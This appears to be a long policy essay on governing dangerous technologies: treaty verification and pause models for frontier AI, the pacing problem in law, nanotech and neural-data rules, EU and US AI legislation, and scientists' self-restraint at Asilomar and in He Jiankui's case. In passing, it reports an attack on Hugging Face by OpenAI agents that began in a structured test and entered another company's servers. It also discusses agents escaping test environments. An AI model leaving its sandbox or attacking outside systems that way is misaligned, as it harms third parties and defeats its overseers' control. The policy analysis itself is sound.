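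*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep it unclear which providers might let an order through. If 80 per cent of providers screened and each caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would have a 72 per cent chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). That would deter many people, particularly if providers reported suspicious customers, but it would be far from certain to stop somebody who kept trying.

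ChinaTalk recommends putting the screening of DNA orders on the agenda of the US-China AI talks, since it is fairly easy to verify and does little to slow AI development. This makes sense, because each country could send harmless test orders to the other's companies and compare the results. These tests would not detect a state weapons programme that makes its own DNA.

### Two views of AI verification

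In December 2025 Dasdan called AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". Anyone can copy a model's weights in moments or train a system in secret, and nobody can test for a dangerous capability until the system that has it exists. He adds that limits on chips lose their effect as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. Electricity use proves little, since the owner of a data centre can say that the power was used for cryptocurrency or scientific computing. But Dasdan accepts that specialised hardware is easier to detect than software.

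In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments check compliance, but he is unsure whether together they would be enough. He also led the work on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so he has a stake in showing that governments could check compliance.

Compliance is easier to check at known companies than in secret projects. Auditors could work in the companies' offices full-time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most of its secrets. Inspectors could also review the training methods used on large, declared groups of chips. A secret team might find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more to get the full benefit. If it tried to use a declared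 data centre, the inspectors might spot the unfamiliar method.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide to find about half of the new methods in two well-known AI models. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. Governments would therefore have to rely heavily on spies and whistleblowers. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

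Inspectors could also demand entry to a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, but no member has ever requested one. Whistleblowers may become less useful if AI systems come to do most AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff who might report it.

Scher and Dasdan agree that chips are easier to find than software, and neither claims that inspectors could find every small experiment. They disagree partly about how good verification has to be. Dasdan emphasises that a cheat could escape notice, while Scher asks whether many imperfect checks could give governments enough confidence. If five independent checks each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. That is poor protection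 if a single secret project could end in catastrophe, but it might be enough to deter a government from trying. In practice, the checks would not be fully independent, since a project hidden deep inside an army may escape both informers and inspectors.

They also differ over how much a secret project could achieve. If a few hundred hidden chips could produce a dangerous system, monitoring the big data centres would be falsely reassuring. If it still took tens of thousands, a violator would have to build something large or misuse a site that inspectors already visit. The word "fundamentally" is too strong, given what Dasdan concedes about hardware, but he is right that a way of checking that works today may not work in five years.

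### How long a pause could hold

Even good inspectors may discover a violation too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability work, the leader must discover this and restart its own before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available to do so the response window.

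The window is longer than six months at first because the follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to learn. In a simple version with steady research speeds,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own. With u at 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months.

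During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up, even though neither side's AI has visibly improved. If it starts after 24 months, it needs only 5.74 months.

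Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to such a pause and keep to it. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it goes unanswered, but only 1 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p that high. If they would uncover a continuing breach at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months long, then p is 1 − e^(−mw), and m has to be at least 0.383 ÷ w.

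Monitoring at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
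|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window passes the critical length at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race, which is worth 1, than pay for enough monitoring. Racing is also a stable outcome before then, so the model shows that cooperation is possible up to that date, not that it will happen. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

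| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

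Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. When monitoring costs are halved, the agreement still holds at month 31.8, because from then on a cheat would not have time to catch up before the other side restarted on schedule at month 36. A rival with as much compute as the leader is a harder problem because it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. Halving monitoring costs would make an agreement with such a rival possible for a while.

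In the model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would stop the window from shrinking. Gan does not work out this remedy in detail, but it is a good reason for Plan A to put the supply of new chips under joint control.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so none of these dates is a forecast. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive on its own. In the simulation, even a follower that cheats from the first day doesn't reach the most advanced level first, because the leader restarts on schedule and gets there in month 39.6.

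The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The example puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent, but the underlying simulation gives about 80 per cent. At the higher figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather wait than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, and cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carried a 28 per cent risk, the countries would gain so little from a pause that cooperation would be supportable for only the first few days.

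Deterrence is also a low standard. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take a monitoring rate of about 0.25, which would reduce each country's payoff by 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. A false alarm could also restart a race for no reason, but the inspectors in Gan's model never raise one.

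The largest omission in Gan's model is the loss of security that comes with transparency, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring and says that this loss lies outside the model. Coe and Vaynman leave out the expense of inspectors, which they consider negligible next to the costs of arming and conflict. In a rough calculation, if each country also lost 0.5 in security by opening its data centres, it would have only 1 left to spend on monitoring. The critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and cooperation would stop being supportable just before month 6.

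### Trials that would narrow the dispute

Some of these numbers could be measured before anyone signs a treaty. A government could hide groups of chips on its own territory, ranging from eight chips to several thousand, and ask a separate team to find them using satellite pictures, electricity records and interviews. This test would show the size below which searchers usually fail, and another team could measure what a group of that size can achieve. Dasdan's claim would look much weaker if the searchers reliably found every group large enough to be dangerous. If they missed such groups, Scher's checks on declared data centres would protect against far less than they seem to.

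In a data centre that accepts inspection, engineers could plant forbidden training methods among ordinary work, then measure how many the reviewers find and how often they wrongly flag permitted work. A second team should try to learn the company's secrets through the same inspection system. Running both tests together would show how much security a country gives up for each improvement in detection, the quantity missing from Gan's model. American and Chinese officials could try this first on an old AI model whose secrets no longer matter much.

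A timed drill would be even cheaper. Organisers could stage a mock violation without warning and record how long officials take to notice it, agree on who is responsible and prepare to restart. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting makes cooperation end about four months earlier, so slow decisions by committees could do as much harm as poor sensors.

Testers could send disguised but harmless orders to synthetic DNA companies in several countries and publish the overall results without naming the companies that failed. Governments would need to repeat the tests regularly because the screening software and the methods of evading it keep changing.

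Small trials can give too much confidence. Inspectors who found all of twenty planted violations might still miss as many as 14 per cent of such violations in general, since a team with that miss rate would find all twenty about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A real violator would also have more money, more time and a better idea of what inspectors look for than the people running the trial. A failed trial is therefore more informative than a successful one, because inspectors who can't find a breach planted by their own colleagues are unlikely to find one hidden by a foreign army.

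## Whether laws can be written in time

Inspectors can only check compliance with rules that already exist. Legislators who act early may forbid the wrong thing, because nobody yet knows what the dangers are. If they wait for good evidence, the technology may be too common or too profitable to change.

### Why laws come late

The British scholar David Collingridge described this choice in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve it, and advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

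The pacing problem is that law moves more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, who proposed governance coordinating committees with Wallach, helped to popularise the term. Even legislators who understood a technology perfectly could fall behind it. If its capability doubled every six months and a bill took three years to pass, there would be six doublings in that time, and the law would apply to systems 64 times as capable as those its drafters knew.

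Laws can also come late because powerful people don't want them. In 1924 five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey, and the next year scientists warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public. American companies kept selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996. A delay of seventy years can't be explained by ignorance or slow procedure.

When lawmakers don't know enough about a technology, the remedies are research, compulsory reporting and laws that are easy to revise. When procedure is slow, the remedy is a shortcut, such as letting an agency write the details. When politicians lack the will to act, the remedies are votes and public pressure. The wrong remedy can make things worse, because another study gives unwilling politicians an excuse to wait, and a faster procedure only helps ill-informed ones to pass a bad law sooner.

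### Nanotechnology and the missing replicators

Nanotechnology is a nearly complete test of early rule-making, because people proposed rules for it a generation ago. Drexler warned in 1986 that self-replicating machines might consume the natural world, a danger he called "gray goo". The Foresight Institute issued guidelines against such machines in 2000. In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study to consider self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The National Research Council responded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do.

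By then Drexler had revised his warning. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could hold its molecular machines in fixed positions, like robots on an assembly line, and receive chemicals and instructions from outside. It could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still double repeatedly, but nothing in it could survive on its own outside the factory. They thought a runaway replicator was unlikely to appear by accident, because it would be difficult to design and useless to a manufacturer. They worried more about cheap new weapons and an arms race.

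A national ban in 2000 on every machine able to copy itself would have outlawed the desktop factory, which Phoenix and Drexler considered safe, but would not have covered the nanoparticles that companies were already selling. Foresight's guideline would have allowed the desktop factory because the factory could not copy itself in nature. However, Phoenix and Drexler both wanted molecular manufacturing to go ahead, and their revision is untested because nobody has built either kind of machine.

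Nanotechnology reached the market as powders and coatings, and officials had to ask whether a familiar substance becomes more toxic in very small grains. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, even when the same chemical was already on sale in larger grains. The European Union mostly did this by amending existing laws. Since 2013, cosmetics companies have had to notify officials of most nanomaterials in their products and put the word "nano" on the label. Since 2018, manufacturers have needed approval before putting engineered nanomaterials into food as new ingredients. The EU's main chemicals law did not set out detailed requirements for nanomaterials until 2020, sixteen years after the British recommendation.

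Ignorance caused some of that delay, because toxicologists needed new tests and officials disagreed about how many particles in a powder had to be tiny before the whole powder counted as a nanomaterial. Slow procedure caused most of the rest. The delay seems to have been tolerable because regulators can take a harmful sunscreen off the shelves, whereas nobody could recall a replicator once it was loose in the environment.

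The most useful early law on nanomaterials would probably have required companies to report what they were making. Such a law would have been worth having whichever fear proved correct. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to report voluntarily, and 29 had sent in data by the end of the year. The agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. France made reporting compulsory in 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year.

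### Laws on brain data

Governments have acted much earlier on brain-machine interfaces, while few people own one.

| Measure | What it protects | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Brain activity and the information drawn from it | The state, and companies through the courts | Supreme Court order against Emotiv in 2023 |
| Colorado's privacy law (amended 2024) | Neural data, if a business uses it to identify people | Businesses that handle many people's data | No announced penalty over neural data by the end of 2025 |
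| California's privacy law (amended 2024) | Neural data from the brain or other nerves | Larger businesses and data traders | No announced penalty over neural data by the end of 2025 |
| UNESCO's recommendation (November 2025) | Mental privacy and freedom of thought, with extra care for children and workers | Nobody directly; it asks member states to act | None possible; states report on their progress |

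The Chilean case began when Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain's electrical activity and stored the recordings on the company's servers, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence. A lower court rejected his complaint, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. A bill with more detailed rules had passed Chile's Senate in 2021 but stalled in the lower house, so the judges had to apply a very general sentence in the constitution to the headset.

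Critics say existing law was enough. The Supreme Court relied partly on older Chilean laws about personal data and consent to research, so Girardi might have won without the amendment. Medical regulators already review implants, and European privacy law gives special protection to health data. The German legal scholar Jan-Christoph Bublitz has argued that new "neurorights" add little to the rights people already have and could devalue those existing rights.

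This objection is strong for implants but weaker for headsets that promise better sleep or concentration, because medical regulators generally do not oversee them and American health privacy law covers mainly hospitals, doctors and insurers. In 2024 the NeuroRights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, examined the policies of 30 consumer companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' brain data without meaningful limits. The foundation has a stake in that result, but anyone can read the policies.

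The state laws have a different flaw. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from data that did not come from nerves. An employer who learns that a driver is tired is therefore handling neural data if the information came from a headset, but not if it came from a camera watching the driver's eyes. If the harm comes from what the employer learns, the law should treat both cases the same.

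### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's main law on AI fell behind the technology while legislators were still writing it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on what a system was used for. A program that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. A model like that can screen applicants, write poems and look for flaws in software, so it did not clearly fit any one category of use. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they agreed on the text in December 2023.

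Under these rules, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. It can now demand documents, test models and order developers to withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

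The strict duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they would now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators designed these duties first, but the rules they added in a hurry will now take effect earlier. The committees writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies had no finished standards to follow. Many companies had also lobbied for a postponement, so slow procedure and lack of will both contributed to the delay.

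### California's second attempt

California wrote its first AI safety law in about a year. Governor Gavin Newsom assembled a group of experts in 2024, received their report in June 2025 and signed the law, SB 53, that September, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). The law makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too soon may entrench useless rules but waiting leaves people exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use.

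A less flattering explanation for the law's modesty is lobbying. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, saying that it looked only at the largest models and might give people false confidence. In September 2026 he told state agencies to draft new rules that included a "kill switch" from the bill he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He had better evidence of danger by then, but he had already seen the kill switch proposal two years earlier, so a lack of evidence explains only part of the delay.

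On 18 November 2026 his administration recommended a far stronger law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own.

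The shorter deadline would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until eight days after it had died down. For a fast-moving accident, a duty to monitor agents continuously would matter more than a duty to report quickly.

The report proposes giving California the power to cap automated AI research but advises against using it yet. *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, objects that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin), Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, points out another weak spot: when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, but not the cap.

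### Congress and the president

Washington's delay has more to do with political will. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah Republican's mild transparency bill, though there was no federal law to take its place, according to *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Opponents of regulation also stalled a federal bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that this hurt them, because Illinois legislators used the time to pass a stricter law that requires outside audits.

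The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, although it had no statute giving it specific authority to block the release. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Without a law, officials may still restrict a technology, but companies cannot tell in advance what officials will allow and have no clear decision to challenge in court.

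Congress now has several serious bills to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models become more capable.

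The parties' positions on state laws have shifted. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding duties in several areas. Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Winning enough votes is the harder problem. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would have to win over roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Transformer's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) accepts that the prospects for federal legislation look grim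 if there are only a few months to act, and considers the states more promising. But it also points out that Congress can move fast when it wants to. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How late each law would be

Some supporters of these bills think they have very little time. Wiblin says recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027, so measures to slow it must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. That forecast comes from people who are already alarmed, but it has some support. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. However, research that goes twice as fast can still depend heavily on people.

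Suppose, generously, that each of the following became law on 1 March 2027. The last column again assumes that capability doubles every six months.

| Route | When its main duties would begin | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| California urgency law | 1 March 2027 | None |
| California special session ending that day | About the end of May 2027 | 1.4 times |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | Rules due at the end of May 2027 | 1.4 times |
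| Ordinary California law | 1 January 2028 | 3.2 times |
| SAFE AI Act | September 2028 | 8 times |

An urgency law needs two-thirds of both houses of California's legislature, which would make the strongest rules harder to pass. In a special session, the legislature can pass a law by a simple majority. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) says a law passed this way would take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends, which is consistent with the state constitution. Newsom told reporters that leaving the work to his successor would delay it by five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). He plans an executive order so that agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. This is a sensible way to deal with slow procedure, though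 the preparation would be wasted if the bills fail.

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt a model, which partly offsets the 18-month wait before the other duties begin. Some of that wait is useful because the evaluators still have to be hired and trained. But if Wiblin is right about 2027, most of the Act would take effect more than a year too late.

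A law written quickly can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Their bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A lawyer might argue that the attack left the test once the agents entered another company's servers, but a bill written because of the attack should settle that question explicitly.

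### Laws that expect to be wrong

Legislators can't know in advance what changes a law will need, but they can include ways to correct it later. Each of the main tools for doing this can lead to a different kind of error.

| Tool | What it helps with | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ignorance | Protection lapses while the danger remains |
| Capability threshold | Ignorance about which uses will be harmful | Dangerous systems fall below the line and harmless ones above it |
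| Licensing | Harm that nobody can undo after release | Useful products wait, and private use escapes |
| Delegated rule-making | Slow procedure | Officials do too little, or more than legislators intended |
| Emergency powers | Slow procedure in a crisis | False alarms, or an order that comes too late |

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A ban on replicators that expired after ten years would have done little lasting damage to nanotechnology. But opponents of a protective law can let it expire by doing nothing. A law with a sunset clause can also block other protections until it expires. A federal draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. With capability doubling every six months, it would have grown 64-fold before the states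 could respond.

Thresholds determine which systems a law covers. The Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Cost and revenue are easy to measure but are poor guides to how dangerous a system is. If the price of computing halved every two years, a developer could repeat a $180 million training run for $90 million two years later, and the same model would fall outside the law. The European Commission can adjust its threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new Act, which helps only if officials use that power.

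A threshold based on harm has the opposite weakness. Anthropic's draft federal bill, obtained by Politico, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would protect developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary orders. But officials may have only days to prevent a disaster by the time they can prove it is imminent.

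Under an emergency power, a model stays in use until officials act, whereas under a licence nobody may release it until officials approve. Licensing therefore suits irreversible harms, but it can also delay useful products for years and favour large companies. The proposal in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) goes furthest, since every AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress itself to approve its right to operate. Congress moves much more slowly than the companies it would be overseeing. A licence that applies only at release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not cover agents that escape from a company's private tests.

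On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a milder delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A fixed wait works even if nobody yet knows what to test for, but it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones, and three months may be too short to find a well-hidden fault. Representative Greg Casar instead wants to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

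When legislators delegate rule-making, they set the aim and let an agency write and update the details. The SAFE AI Act does this for its limits on capability growth. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs saying the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency can revise a test in months, but it can also leave its powers unused. The Commerce Department answers to a president who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If an agency does act ambitiously, a company could challenge any limit that Congress had described only vaguely, because since 2024 American courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

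Emergency powers are quick, and false alarms are their main danger. Suppose a true emergency occurs in one week out of 500, and that a monitoring system detects 90 per cent of emergencies but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks. The chance that any given alarm is real is

0.9 × 0.002 ÷ (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 15 per cent.

Officials who shut a model down at every alarm would be wrong more than five times out of six, and hospitals might be using the model. California's proposal includes safeguards against wrong shutdowns. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence, would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and would lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. These safeguards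 reduce the harm from a wrong order, but they don't help when an order comes too late, because a shutdown cannot reach copies of a model that have already left the company's computers.

Legislators can use these tools to make a decision last, for example by writing a licence requirement that stays in force when their successors lose interest. The tools do not create the political will to make that decision.

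### What would show that early law helped

Supporters of early law need to know what would have happened without it, and the simplest way to find out is to compare similar places. Researchers could buy the same brain headset in California and in a state with no law on neural data, ask the company in each case to delete the recordings, and see whether it does. If the company treats all its American customers alike, researchers could instead compare its policies before and after the first state laws took effect, starting with the NeuroRights Foundation's survey of 30 companies. They should also count the headsets on sale in Chile and in a neighbouring country, to see whether legal protection has driven useful products away.

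Comparing jurisdictions would be harder for AI because a few companies sell the same models everywhere. A California law may therefore change what a customer in Texas gets. Counts of incidents are misleading too, since a law that requires reports will make accidents appear to increase. Similarly, the French nanomaterials register revealed powders that already existed.

A better measure would be how long a company takes to notice and stop an agent that escapes its test environment. Auditors could stage harmless escapes before a monitoring law took effect and again a year later, at companies just above the law's revenue threshold and others just below it. If only the companies above the threshold had become much faster, much of the improvement would be due to the law. If both groups had improved equally, they had probably learned from the Hugging Face attack and would have improved without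 the law.

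## Whether scientists and developers keep to limits they set themselves

Until a law takes effect, the only limits on a new technology may be the ones its makers accept. Biologists agreed on such limits in the 1970s and mostly kept them. Geneticists had an understanding about editing human embryos, and in 2018 one scientist ignored it. AI companies made several promises of restraint in 2026, and outsiders can already compare some of those promises with the companies' actions.

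### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found a fairly easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like his.

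In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking scientists everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that nobody had shown these experiments to be harmful.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They matched containment to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the riskiest needed sealed rooms kept at lower air pressure so that any leak would draw air in. They added a biological barrier by using a weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from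 highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

The National Institutes of Health based its June 1976 funding rules on this plan. The purely voluntary period therefore lasted less than two years, and throughout it scientists knew that their main funder was preparing rules.

As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere kept to the 1974 pause. The known breaches of the later guidelines were small. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and started again with an approved one.

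Compliance was fairly easy in the 1970s. Few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, and their leaders mostly knew one another. A scientist who broke the pause could hardly publish the result. Waiting delayed most researchers by only months, their rivals were waiting too, and no company yet had a product to sell. Compliance became easier still once experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Because the experiments turned out to be mostly harmless, this history shows that scientists can keep a pause, but not that the pause prevented a disaster.

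### What Asilomar left out

The organisers invited mainly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The following year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents with no background in the field heard the evidence and let the work go ahead with extra safety conditions. That outcome weakens the usual argument for excluding the public, that frightened laymen would ban everything.

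Asilomar's organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that participants could concentrate on laboratory safety, which made agreement much easier. But Soviet scientists attended while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret germ-weapons network that later used the new methods. The participants also left later scientists without an agreed position on changing the human germline.

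### He Jiankui's experiment

Scientists returned to that subject once CRISPR made editing cheap. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The consensus was real but weakening. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui apparently took this as encouragement.

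He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, edited embryos whose fathers had HIV to try to disable CCR5, a gene most strains of the virus need to enter human cells. Doctors could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The edits did not match the natural variant that protects some people, and one of the twins kept an unaltered copy of the gene, so she probably gained little or no protection. A third edited child was born in 2019.

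Several American scientists had known of the plan or the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus of Stanford and Mark DeWitt of Berkeley both advised He Jiankui not to go ahead. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this". None of them spoke out publicly. They had heard in confidence, and no international body existed to receive such a report, so it was not obvious whom they should tell. In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended creating a way for people to report unethical gene editing.

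Colleagues condemned He Jiankui after the news broke, but the state imposed the heavier penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

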